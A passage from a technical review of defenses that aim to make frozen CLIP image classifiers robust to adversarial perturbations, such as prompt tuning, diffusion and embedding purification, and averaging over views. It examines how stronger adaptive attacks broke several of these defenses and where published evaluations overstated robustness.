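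Measurements by Jang and colleagues suggest that the views are not independent enough to prevent this. They compared how the attack moved each view's embedding from its clean position. Although the attack targeted only the unaltered image, these displacements had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 on ViT-B/16, so the perturbation pushed the altered views' embeddings partly in the same direction. An attack optimized for the altered views could presumably align the displacements further.

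An attacker who includes the tuning in the attack gains little from differentiating through it (full unrolling). R-TPT, like T-VSS, takes a single Adam step, and Adam's first step is nearly the learning rate times the sign of the gradient. Differentiating exactly through a sign gives nearly the same result as treating the tuned prompt as a constant, so the attacker can recompute the prompt at every attack step and hold it fixed on the backward pass.

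*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines its attacker in this stronger way, as one who knows all components, including the prompts and the encoders, and maximizes the loss of the complete system. The paper's defense, CLBP, passes information between CLIP's two encoders. One small network turns the class embeddings into extra inputs for the image encoder, and a second turns the resulting image embedding into a change to the text prompt. CLBP then combines 32 views with weights like those of R-TPT.

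CLBP requires training its two networks and starting prompt on labeled, attacked images, though CLIP's encoders stay frozen. This makes it closer to TAPT than to R-TPT, but unlike TAPT, it doesn't optimize anything at test time.

Under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, CLBP scores 58.42% on ImageNet, compared with 65.96% on clean images. On pictures of pets, it scores 81.68% under attack and 85.04% on clean images. These would be exceptional results for a frozen encoder, since TeCoA, which retrains the whole encoder, scores 18.89% on ImageNet in the same table. But the table doesn't use the same attacker for every defense, and its TTC scores come from Xing and colleagues, whose attacker didn't know about TTC. The gap between CLBP and TTC therefore doesn't show which better resists an informed attacker.

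Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for CLBP's stability. If z* is the image embedding on which the loop settles, they show that a perturbation δ changes it by a limited amount:

‖z*(x + δ) − z*(x)‖ ≤ Lₓ‖δ‖ / (1 − q)

Here q measures how much a change in the embedding carries through one round of the loop, and Lₓ measures how much the image encoder's output changes when the pixels change. The measured q is about 0.0001, so the loop amplifies almost nothing and the bound is almost exactly Lₓ‖δ‖. But a large Lₓ is what makes CLIP vulnerable. The theorem therefore shows that repeating the loop can't make the damage much worse, but not that the loop reduces it.

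The high scores therefore depend on whether ten steps of PGD found the harmful perturbations. Each step through CLBP already averages over 32 views, so the gradient is less noisy than it would be with a single view. But adding a few EOT draws would be a weak check, since the attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" needed about 100. A convincing test would increase both the draws and the attack steps until accuracy stopped falling, and would include a gradient-free attack.

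## Can the perturbation be removed from the image or its embedding?

Tuning a text prompt leaves the embedding of an attacked image where the attack has put it. Purification tries to move the image or its embedding back. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and a perturbation pushes an image slightly out of that part. A defender with a model of how probable an input x is can climb toward more probable inputs:

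x ← x + α∇log p(x)

Here p(x) is the estimated probability of x among clean data and α is the step size. The rule needs no label and no examples of attacks, so in principle it also works against new attacks. But because it doesn't use the correct class, purification moves an attacked picture of a cat toward a dog if a probable picture of a dog is closer than one of a cat.

### Adding noise to the picture and removing it

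Most purifiers that work on pixels use a diffusion model. The best known is DiffPure, from 2022. It doesn't follow the gradient of log p directly but goes through three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise ε, which gives x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε. The constant ᾱ sets how much of the image remains.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps until a clean picture is left.
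3. Pass this picture to the classifier.

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) put several such purifiers in front of a frozen CLIP, using 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noising steps. These steps scale the image by about 0.95 (√ᾱ) and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, for pixel values from −1 to 1. That is about 41/255 of the pixel range, or five times a perturbation of 8/255. The diffusion model then reconstructs the fine detail using patterns learned from photographs, ideally removing the perturbation along with the noise.

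Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also erases more of the details that identify the object. The choice of diffusion model also matters. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purified images for CLIP with the part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that draws pictures. This reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 31.2%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 9.0%.

MANI-Pure, the defense that Huang and colleagues propose, distributes the noise unevenly. They found that perturbations are concentrated in high frequencies, meaning fine texture, while large shapes and smooth areas change little. MANI-Pure splits the image into frequency bands and gives more weight to bands with a low average magnitude M:

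w = 1 / (M^γ + ε₀)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the weights differ, and ε₀ prevents division by zero. The weights determine how much noise each pixel receives. MANI-Pure also uses an earlier method, FreqPure, which copies the low-frequency magnitudes of the incoming image back into the picture at every denoising step. The table gives accuracies in percent for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and 512 test images:

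| Purifier | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| DiffPure | 86.52 | 85.55 | 85.35 | 84.96 |
| FreqPure | 91.77 | 90.17 | 90.82 | 87.89 |
| CLIPure, which purifies the embedding | 93.55 | 89.06 | 90.04 | 83.01 |
| MANI-Pure | 94.14 | 91.02 | 92.19 | 88.67 |

Huang and colleagues describe these attacks as strong and adaptive, yet none of them lowers DiffPure's accuracy by even two points. Other groups have measured much larger drops.

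### DiffPure's robustness under better attacks

Attacking DiffPure properly takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step, each of which is a pass through a large network, and average over the random noise. Wesego and Rooshenas cite two re-evaluations, by Lee and Kim in 2023 and DiffBreak in 2025, as evidence that attacks that skip either part can greatly overstate robustness. The following scores are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using ordinary image classifiers of different sizes rather than CLIP, so small differences between rows mean little.

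| Attack | Robust accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| AutoAttack | 71.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD with EOT | 51.25% | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| PGD with 200 steps, 20 EOT draws and exact gradients | 42.20% | Dou and colleagues |

The last figure is from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it doesn't get useful gradients. The exact method can differentiate through the whole process without running out of memory because it recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them all. The paper's own purifier shows a similar gap between attacks. One version keeps 64.97% under AutoAttack and 50.57% under the long PGD attack, even though both attacks had full gradients. The lower figure may still be too high,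 because this purifier moves each pixel by the sign of a gradient, which shatters exact gradients.

DiffBreak goes further by using a different kind of perturbation, made of smooth, low-frequency changes that are kept inconspicuous with a measure of how similar two images look to people. A diffusion model is unlikely to remove such changes because they resemble natural variation in photographs. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. The result isn't comparable with the table, since the attack isn't limited to a fixed pixel budget and the test used only 64 images. In the same test, two purifiers that Wesego and Rooshenas had designed scored 85% and 90%.

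The low-frequency attack is also relevant to MANI-Pure, which adds noise to weak frequency bands, mostly the high ones, and deliberately preserves the low-frequency magnitudes of the incoming image. An attacker who knows this would put the perturbation into the low frequencies. Huang and colleagues observed their high-frequency pattern in standard attacks, which were not designed to avoid those bands.

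DiffPure's 85.55% in front of CLIP is therefore hard to believe. Plain CLIP is as vulnerable as the classifiers behind the lower scores, and the purifier is the same in principle. Huang and colleagues used only 10 attack steps and 10 EOT draws. Some of their attacks were too weak even against undefended CLIP. When they limited the perturbation's total length to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel, PGD left undefended CLIP with 55.86% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 0.00%. The stated step size for all attacks is 0.007, and if each step had that length, ten steps could cover at most 0.07, or 14% of the 0.5 limit.

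### Why CLIPure moves to the embedding

Zhang and colleagues asked whether purification would work better in another space. They describe an attack as a random process that turns clean inputs x_ben into attacked inputs x_adv in small steps, and purification as a process that runs in the opposite direction. Their "purification risk" is the KL divergence between the two processes, which is zero if purification exactly retraces the attack. They derive a lower bound for it:

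risk ≥ ½ E[ ‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² σ²Δt ] − KL( p(x_adv) ‖ p(x_ben) )

Here σ is the amount of randomness in the process, and Δt is a short time interval that depends on the size of the perturbation. The first term is small if the probability changes smoothly around attacked inputs. The second subtracts the divergence between attacked and clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that purification should take place in a smooth space where attacked inputs differ clearly from clean ones.

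Zhang and colleagues then looked for such a space. They used AutoAttack against plain CLIP to perturb 512 ImageNet images, and estimated how probable the clean and attacked versions were. Under a strong diffusion model for pixels, the estimates barely differed between the two groups. In CLIP's embedding space, the divergence between the groups was several orders of magnitude larger, so they chose to purify embeddings.

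The derivation contains a sign error that reverses this conclusion. It takes the logarithm of a product of two ratios, one for the transitions between inputs and one for the distributions of attacked and clean inputs. This should give a sum, but the paper writes a difference. The paper states that the right-hand side equals a KL divergence, which is never negative, yet the minus sign would make it negative whenever the second term is larger than the first. With the correct sign, a larger divergence between attacked and clean inputs increases the risk. This is intuitive, because purification has more to undo when the attack has moved the input farther.

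Even a correct lower bound on the risk couldn't show that a defense works, because the risk may be far higher. The measurements are also limited because the attacker had no reason to make the attacked images' embeddings look ordinary.

### The two versions of CLIPure

CLIPure has two versions, which estimate the probability of an image embedding z in different ways. CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion prior of DALL-E 2, a network that generates CLIP image embeddings from text and has therefore learned what such embeddings look like. The defense adds noise ε to the embedding and has the network predict that noise. A small error indicates a probable embedding:

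log p(z) ≈ −E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, b) − ε‖² + C

In this formula, z_t is the noisy embedding, t is the noise level, ε_θ is the network's prediction and C is a constant. The vector b is the text embedding of "a photo of a.", a prompt with the class name left out.

CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It assumes that an image embedding is more probable the more it resembles this blank prompt:

log p(z) ∝ cos(z, b)

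In practice, b is an average over 80 such prompts. Both versions take ten gradient steps of size η = 30 and then classify the result as usual. Before each step, they scale the embedding to a length of one, because CLIP compares only directions. Zhang and colleagues call this normalization critical. Without it, they found it hard to get more than 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet, even after trying many step sizes and optimizers.

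With normalization, the scores were far higher than those of any earlier method. The attack used the two gradient-based parts of AutoAttack that rely on APGD, with 100 steps each. These are the results in percent, with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder:

| Test | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet at 4/255 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
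| Average of 13 datasets at 2/255 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| Average of 13 datasets at 4/255 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 32.4 |

CLIPure-Cos took only 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP, while CLIPure-Diff took 28 times as long and DiffPure took more than 6,000 times as long.

CLIPure's scores barely fell when the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, which was already a warning sign. CLIPure-Cos lost 1.4 points and CLIPure-Diff lost 0.7, while the adversarially fine-tuned FARE encoder lost 13.5. On pictures of cars, CLIPure-Diff's score rose from 65.9% to 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues originally attributed this to random sampling.

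### What the cosine steps do to an embedding

The formula for CLIPure-Cos shows that it can hardly remove a perturbation. Let u be the embedding after scaling to length one, and let b have length one as well. Each step computes

u ← u + η( b − cos(u, b) · u )

and then rescales the result. The right-hand side contains only u and b. After any number of steps, the purified embedding is therefore a weighted sum of the original embedding u₀ and the blank prompt:

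u_N = A · u₀ + B · b

The weights A and B depend only on how similar u₀ is to b. If an attack has moved the embedding toward "dog", most of that shift is still in u₀, and CLIPure-Cos cannot subtract it.

A step size of 30 is also so large that the embedding swings back and forth past b. Suppose it starts 78° from b (a cosine similarity of 0.2). The first step takes it 10° past b, and the second brings it back to 69° on the original side. After ten steps it is at 58°, and the weights are A = 0.87 and B = 0.35. After nine steps, A would be negative, and CLIP would tend to favor the classes that the image resembles least. The defense therefore preserves clean accuracy only because the number of steps is even. Zhang and colleagues now give a similar explanation, in which the embedding oscillates and ends up near its original direction.

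Suppose an attack has left an image of a cat with a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.26 to "dog". After purification, the image's own contribution is still larger for "dog" by 0.87 × 0.02, or about 0.017. The prediction changes to "cat" only if the blank prompt is closer to "cat" than to "dog" by at least 0.05. But then every image with the same similarity to the blank prompt would also shift toward "cat", including pictures of dogs.

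One explanation for the failed attacks is that Zhang and colleagues left PyTorch's create_graph option off in their original experiments, which detached the inner gradients. The large steps may have made the problem worse. Each rescaling divides the attack's gradient by the length of the updated vector, which ranges from about 5 to 29 in the example. Normally, the change in the correction offsets this shrinkage, but the detached gradient omits that change. After ten steps, less than a trillionth of the gradient remains. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the shrinkage does no harm as long as the computer can still represent the number. In half precision, a common format for running CLIP, it would round to zero.

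This would also explain why normalization seemed critical. Without it, a step size of 30 moves an embedding of length 10 by about 3, so the detached gradient shrinks very little and the attack still works. Normalization may have weakened the attack's gradient without making CLIPure's predictions more stable.

### The corrected scores

Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the CIFAR-10 test in 2026 with the inner gradients preserved. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, both versions of CLIPure scored 0.0%.

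On its own, this result would call for some caution. It comes from a preprint that promotes a rival purifier, and it covers a single dataset. But the current version of Zhang and colleagues' paper confirms the central point. A notice at the start of the experiments explains that the attacks were not truly adaptive and that the setup caused gradient obfuscation. An appendix adds new tests. The table shows all these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent:

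| Attack | Source | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, inner gradients missing | Zhang and colleagues | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| BPDA with 20 EOT draws, original test | Zhang and colleagues | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| AutoAttack, inner gradients preserved | Wesego and Rooshenas | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack | Zhang and colleagues | 3.7 | 74.6 |

The appendix text gives 3.32% for CLIPure-Cos under Square Attack. Zhang and colleagues also re-ran BPDA on CLIPure-Diff and got 0.1%, but they don't name the dataset. They conclude that both versions are fundamentally vulnerable to attackers with full access.

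Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the missing inner gradients can't affect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that including it from the start would have exposed the problem. Across 13 datasets at 8/255, average accuracy under Square Attack was 3.56% for CLIPure-Cos and 3.61% for undefended CLIP. Their clean accuracies were also nearly identical, at 73.45% and 73.48%. The formula predicts such small differences for a defense that barely changes the classification.

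CLIPure-Diff kept an average accuracy of 59.89% in the same test, which the appendix presents as a definitive breakthrough. Much of that score is probably due to randomness. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss, but CLIPure-Diff draws new noise for every query. If the loss fluctuates as a result, the attack keeps some changes that don't help it and rejects some that do. Averaging several queries for each change would make the comparison more reliable. As long as a gradient-based attack reduces CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to nearly zero, the score only measures how well it resists Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

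The comparison with fine-tuned encoders in that test also looks faulty. It lists FARE and TeCoA with the same average clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos, 73.45%, although another table in the paper gives them 61.1% and 54.2%. It also reports that they keep less than 4% accuracy under Square Attack. The test most likely used the ordinary CLIP weights instead of the fine-tuned ones. If so, the claim that CLIPure-Diff is more than 15 times as robust as the best fine-tuned encoder is based on a comparison with undefended CLIP.

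The paper is still inconsistent. Its abstract still gives the wrong numbers, 91.1% and 72.6%. The appendix still includes the original BPDA scores of 93.5% and 94.6%, and its summary describes CLIPure-Diff as "exceedingly robust" a few pages after the 0.1% result.

Neither group has published a corrected ImageNet score. The geometric argument about CLIPure-Cos doesn't depend on the dataset, so an attack with correct gradients should reduce its 72.6% to nearly the level of undefended CLIP. CLIPure-Diff's 65.0% hasn't been tested with correct gradients, but it came from an attack that lacked the same ones.

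In September 2025, Huang and colleagues reported scores for CLIPure of 90.04% under AutoAttack and 83.01% under BPDA with EOT. These scores agree with the original claims but don't offset the later results, because one successful attack is enough to disprove robustness. Huang and colleagues' description of the attacks doesn't mention whether the inner gradients were preserved. Missing inner gradients shouldn't affect BPDA, which replaces the derivative of the purification step, but Zhang and colleagues' two BPDA results were 94.6% and 0.1%, depending on the implementation. Huang and colleagues' unusually high scores for DiffPure also suggest that their attacks were weak in general.

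### When an attacked image has the embedding of another picture

The failure of CLIPure raises the question of whether a better function of the embedding could succeed. There is a simple argument that it couldn't, provided the attacker is able to do one thing. Let h stand for everything the defense does with the embedding, so that the system's answer for an image x is h(f(x)). Suppose x shows a cat and y is an unaltered picture of a dog. If the attacker finds an image x′ within the budget around x such that

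f(x′) = f(y)

then it follows that

h(f(x′)) = h(f(y))

The system gives the same answer for x′ and y because the information that would distinguish them is lost before h runs. It therefore can't classify both the attacked cat x′ and the dog y correctly. This holds however complicated h is, even if it optimizes something or uses a diffusion model. A random h doesn't help either, because each answer then has the same probability for x′ as for y.

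The argument covers CLIPure and fixed projections such as the one in COLA, but not defenses that also use the image itself. DiffPure changes the image before CLIP encodes it, TTC measures how the embedding changes when the pixels change, and ATAC, which corrects the embedding, compares several altered copies of the image. Under all three, two images with the same embedding can produce different results. The attacker then has to match more than one embedding at once, which is harder but may still be possible.

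It isn't clear whether an attacker can meet the condition. In its favor, an image has far more pixel values than an embedding has numbers. To a first approximation, matching an embedding means solving

J(x)δ = f(y) − f(x)

for the perturbation δ, where J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian. This is a system of a few hundred equations with 150,528 unknowns, so it normally has infinitely many solutions. The open question is whether any of them stays within 1/255 or 4/255 for every pixel, and whether the approximation still holds over that distance.

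Matching also requires much more than causing a wrong answer. A small shift in an image's similarities to two class prompts can change the answer, but the embeddings of a cat picture and a dog picture may differ in many other ways. CLIP's near-zero accuracy under attack therefore doesn't show that matching is possible.

Zhang and colleagues plotted embeddings from 30 CIFAR-10 images and found that the clean and attacked versions formed separate groups. They also examined a single attacked image and found that its similarity to the wrong class was abnormally high, unlike anything in the clean version. A function of the embedding could use such differences to recognize or correct attacked images. But these attacks only had to make CLIP give a wrong answer, so the results don't show how normal an attacker could make the embedding look if they tried.

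A direct test would take many pairs of images x and y from different classes, find the perturbation δ within the budget that minimizes ‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖, and compare the remaining distance with the typical distance between two clean images of the same class. If the remaining distance is smaller, any function that still separated x′ from y would have to be sensitive to differences smaller than ordinary variation within a class, and would probably misclassify many clean images. None of the evaluations of CLIPure includes this test.

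To defeat a particular defense, an attacker only has to reach an embedding that h assigns to the wrong class, even if it doesn't exactly match a real picture's embedding. Attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 did this against both versions of CLIPure. How closely an attacker can match a real picture's embedding matters for future defenses. This may depend on the perturbation budget, so a fixed correction might still be possible at 1/255 even if none can work at 8/255.

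## Does averaging over many views of an image help?

The argument about matching embeddings applies to defenses that encode the image only once. If a defense also encodes crops, mirror images or smaller copies of the image and averages the results, one perturbation has to mislead CLIP on all of these views together. R-TPT and MAC both use this effect, and averaging provides most of R-TPT's robustness. Some other defenses consist only of this averaging.

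### Why an attack may not survive a crop

PGD sets the sign of each pixel change using the gradient computed on one specific image. The ViT-B/32 encoder divides its input into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, and the effect of a change depends on where in its square the pixel lies. Cropping the image moves pixels to other positions in this grid, and enlarging the crop to full size blends neighboring pixels, so many of the signs no longer match the gradient for the new image.

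Mirroring the picture also mirrors the perturbation. If CLIP gave the same output for every picture and its mirror image, the attack would work equally well on both. Averaging therefore protects CLIP only if the encoder gives the same result for all views of a clean picture but reacts differently to small changes in each.

Lowering the resolution can remove part of the perturbation. Suppose a defense replaces every block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average, and an attack has moved each value up or down by 4 steps in no particular pattern. The average typically changes by only 2 steps. But an attacker who expects this can move all four pixels of a block in the same direction, and the averaging removes nothing. The attacker then has a quarter as many values to choose, but that is still 37,632 for an input of 224 × 224 pixels.

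### One perturbation for nine views

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and a defense averages the class scores of nine views (the original and eight crops and flips). The table gives the cat score minus the dog score, so a negative number means "dog".

| View | Clean | Attack on the picture itself | Attack on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Three of the other views, each | 2 | −1 | −1 |
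| The remaining five views, each | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0.22 | −1 |

The attack on the picture changes the answer for four of the nine views, but the average still favors "cat". This attack lowers one score difference by 7, far more than necessary. The attack on the average lowers each difference by only 3 and changes all nine answers.

Averaging scores can give a different answer from a majority vote. If the attack had pushed the first view to −8, the average would have been −0.11 and the answer would have been "dog", even though five of the nine views still favored "cat".

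To attack the average, PGD maximizes

L( (1/n) Σᵢ s(tᵢ(x + δ)), c ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

where tᵢ produces view i, s gives its class scores and n is the number of views. If the defense always uses the same crops, an ordinary gradient is enough, and if it draws new ones, the attacker needs EOT.

A rough calculation shows how much weaker an attack becomes when it must use the same perturbation for all n views. Suppose the gradients for the views are independent and their entries are normally distributed. To a first approximation, the shared perturbation then has 1/√n of the effect on each view that a perturbation made only for that view would have. That is a third for nine views and an eighth for 64. If the gradients for any two views have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction for nine views rises to √(5/9), or about three quarters.

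Even a third of the attack's effect may be enough against CLIP. At 4/255, a third corresponds to the effect of about 1.3/255 on a single view, and PGD at 1/255 already reduces plain CLIP's accuracy to 2.70%. Averaging nine views should therefore offer little protection at 4/255 once the attacker targets the average, though it might protect more images at 1/255. This calculation ignores the curvature of the loss, so it can't replace a test.

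### Modest gains on trained classifiers

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on ordinary image classifiers. Their method, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), averages the class scores of an image, its mirror image and several crops. They kept the crops fixed and differentiable so that attacks would have correct gradients, then ran AutoAttack on the whole ensemble. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

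| Classifier | Budget | Without TTE | With TTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 16.18 | 29.81 |
| ResNet-18 with ordinary training, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| Average of seven adversarially trained models, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.81 | 58.85 |
| Average of three adversarially trained models, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 27.57 | 28.77 |
| Feature Denoising (adversarially trained), ImageNet | 16/255 | 4.23 | 6.44 |

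(For the three CIFAR-100 models, the paper reports an average gain of 1.29 points, but its own scores give 1.19.)

The gains on adversarially trained models are small but credible. Pérez and colleagues reported the best set of views for each model, which may slightly overstate TTE's benefit, but all 13 sets they tried on one CIFAR-10 model helped, by between 0.2 and 2.4 points. Increasing the attack from 5 steps to 100 barely changed the result, and a budget of 64/255 reduced accuracy to 0.01%, as such a large budget should. TTE also enlarged the radius within which two other defenses can mathematically guarantee their answers, by about 10% and 7%. A weak attack can't explain that gain, because the guarantee doesn't depend on an attack.

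The views have to resemble the images the classifier was trained on. When Pérez and colleagues trained a model without crops and then added crops at test time, its robust accuracy fell from 48.64% to between 41% and 47%. Adding blurred copies at test time lowered the accuracy of another classifier, which had not been trained on them, by 3 to 7 points.

The two ResNet-18 networks are the closest comparison to plain CLIP, since neither had adversarial training. TTE nearly doubled robust accuracy for the network with ten classes, but the one with 100 classes had almost none even with TTE. CLIP often has to choose among 100 classes or more, and its accuracy is already close to zero under attacks with half the budget used on these networks.

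### Nine views with frozen CLIP

Xing and colleagues compared their counterattack with TTE, averaging nine views of each image: its mirror image, four crops and the same crops mirrored. *ReACT-CLIP* reports TTE scores for 12 of the same 16 datasets and adds larger budgets. Both papers used ten-step PGD against plain CLIP, so the attack did not take the averaging into account. The figures are average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs where available.

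| Test | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, 16 datasets | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 | – | – |
| TTE, 16 datasets | 61.79 ± 0.13 | 33.28 ± 3.98 | 7.79 ± 3.23 | – | – |
| Plain CLIP, 12 datasets | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTE, 12 datasets | 66.98 | 38.09 | 9.33 | 4.12 | 1.13 |

TTE doesn't reduce clean accuracy, whereas counterattacks do. At 1/255, TTC has the higher average, but part of the gap comes from PCAM, a two-class dataset where TTC scored 52.85% and TTE only 10.62%. Without PCAM, TTC's average falls from 39.17% to 38.3% and TTE's is 34.8%, a difference smaller than the spread between TTE's own runs. TTE did much better on CIFAR-10, scoring 41.35% to TTC's 28.75%.

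At 4/255, most of this protection is gone. More than two thirds of what remains comes from three datasets of everyday objects (STL10, Caltech101 and Caltech256), where TTE kept 23% to 33%. It kept at most 7.2% on each of the other 13. Stronger crops, or more of them, may do better. A plain average of R-TPT's random views kept 31.8% at 4/255, though with a larger encoder and on eight datasets.

The 12-dataset scores at 1/255 and 4/255 almost certainly come from Xing and colleagues' published results, so they aren't independent confirmation. Averaging those published scores over the same 12 datasets gives exactly 38.09% and 9.33%. Since runs differ by several points, a new test would be very unlikely to match both figures to the second decimal. The last two columns contain the new information. At 16/255, TTE scores only 1.13% even though the attacker never considered the other views, so a perturbation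 that large evidently carries over to crops and flips.

Neither paper tested an attack on the averaged prediction. The scores therefore show how TTE does against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and are only upper bounds on how it would do against one who targets the average.

### Why the runs differ so much

TTE's average robust accuracy at 1/255 has a standard deviation of 3.98 points over three runs, compared with 0.02 for TTC. The spread can be larger on individual datasets, such as STL10, where TTE scored 32.56% at 4/255 with a standard deviation of 11.76 points.

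The average score varies this much between runs because the datasets' scores rise and fall together. If they had varied independently, averaging 16 of them would have reduced the standard deviation to about 1.1 points. Instead, the average varies as much as a typical single dataset, whose standard deviation is 3.99 points. The scores at 4/255 show the same pattern.

The crop positions are the most likely reason. The original TTE program draws them at random once and then uses them for every image. A run whose crops leave the perturbation well aligned with the encoder's grid would do badly on every dataset, and a run with luckier positions would do well on all of them. Drawing new crops for each image would have averaged out the differences over thousands of images. Clean accuracy barely varies because a small shift of the crop rarely changes how CLIP classifies an unattacked picture.

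Pérez and colleagues tested the effect of crop position by trying all 81 possible crops of a padded CIFAR-10 image alongside the original. Robust accuracy tended to rise as the crop moved toward the corners but fell again in the corners. A defender could search for good positions in the same way, but the best ones against an attack on plain CLIP may not be the best against an attack on the average over views.

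### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan took the idea much further in 2024 with a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It combines different resolutions of the image and also predictions from different depths of the network. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind CLIPure) describe how it prepares the input. For each resolution dᵢ, the defense computes

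xᵢ = up( down(x, dᵢ) + n₁ ) + n₂

To make each version of an image, the defense shrinks it, adds random noise, enlarges it and adds more noise. The released code also varies the position, contrast and color at random. The network receives all versions stacked into one input, so it classifies an image in one pass.

Each of several layers has its own small classifier, trained to predict the class from that layer's output. The hope is that a perturbation that misleads the last layer won't mislead all the others. A procedure called CrossMax combines their scores:

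1. In each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favorite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest value across the layers, so that its best layer gives it 0.
3. For each class, output its third-highest value.

Here is an example with two classes and five layers:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat after step 1 | Dog after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
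| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0 |

Step 2 changes nothing, because both classes already have a 0. The third-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". A plain average would have given "dog", with 5.6 against 3 for "cat", because layer 5 outweighs the rest.

CrossMax thus limits the damage from a single extreme layer, but it also gives the attacker less information. In the example, the output for "dog" depends only on layer 3, and the output for "cat" is 0 whatever its exact scores are. Small changes in the other four layers don't affect the result, so the gradient doesn't direct the attack toward them. As the image changes, CrossMax may select a different layer, which abruptly changes the gradient's direction. The random noise and color changes then add different errors at every step.

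### Which attack steps broke it

Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its official code and attacked it at 8/255. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
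| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, up to 100 EOT draws, another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. Replacing CrossMax with an ordinary mean strengthened the attack most, either because CrossMax had provided robustness or because it had only hidden the gradient. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of the defense that used the mean, then tested them on the real defense. Robust accuracy fell by about a third or more, so CrossMax had been masking gradients.

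BPDA is usually weaker when the attacker uses the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Here the attackers used it on both, and the perturbations still transferred better than those from a direct attack. The stand-in and the actual defense share all their trained layers and differ only in how they combine the scores.

The first version of this evaluation overstated the damage because of a bug, discovered by Fort, that let perturbations exceed the budget. The table follows the corrected version, which also includes results from a second team that tested the defense at about the same time. An attack based on APGD reduced robust accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. When an image had to withstand both attacks to count as robust, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Pérez and colleagues used kept between 51% and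 63% at the same budget, even without TTE.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan originally supported the defense with pictures as well as scores. They started from a blank image and changed it without limit so that the network would classify it as a cat, and the result had visible cat-like features. Robust networks often produce such images, so the pictures seemed to show that the gradients were meaningful, and on a large scale they may well have been. But an attack at 8/255 needs a reliable gradient close to the image, where the noise and CrossMax interfere most.

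### What frozen CLIP could take from it

The scores for Ensemble Everything Everywhere come from classifiers trained for CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues took ResNet-152 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them with the multi-resolution input. The whole design can't be used with a frozen CLIP, because the standard encoder doesn't accept a stack of resolutions as one input, and CLIP's text embeddings match only the final image embedding, so classifiers for the intermediate layers would need training.

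A defense for frozen CLIP could encode noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combine their scores. Zhang and colleagues mention that the multi-resolution idea works with CLIP for generating and editing images, but those tasks don't measure robustness. A test on frozen CLIP would have to use EOT to attack the combined prediction. If the defense used CrossMax, the attack would have to replace it with a mean.

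For CLIP, averaging scores over views is also a way of changing the embedding. If fᵢ is the embedding of view i, scaled to length one, and g is the text embedding of a class, then

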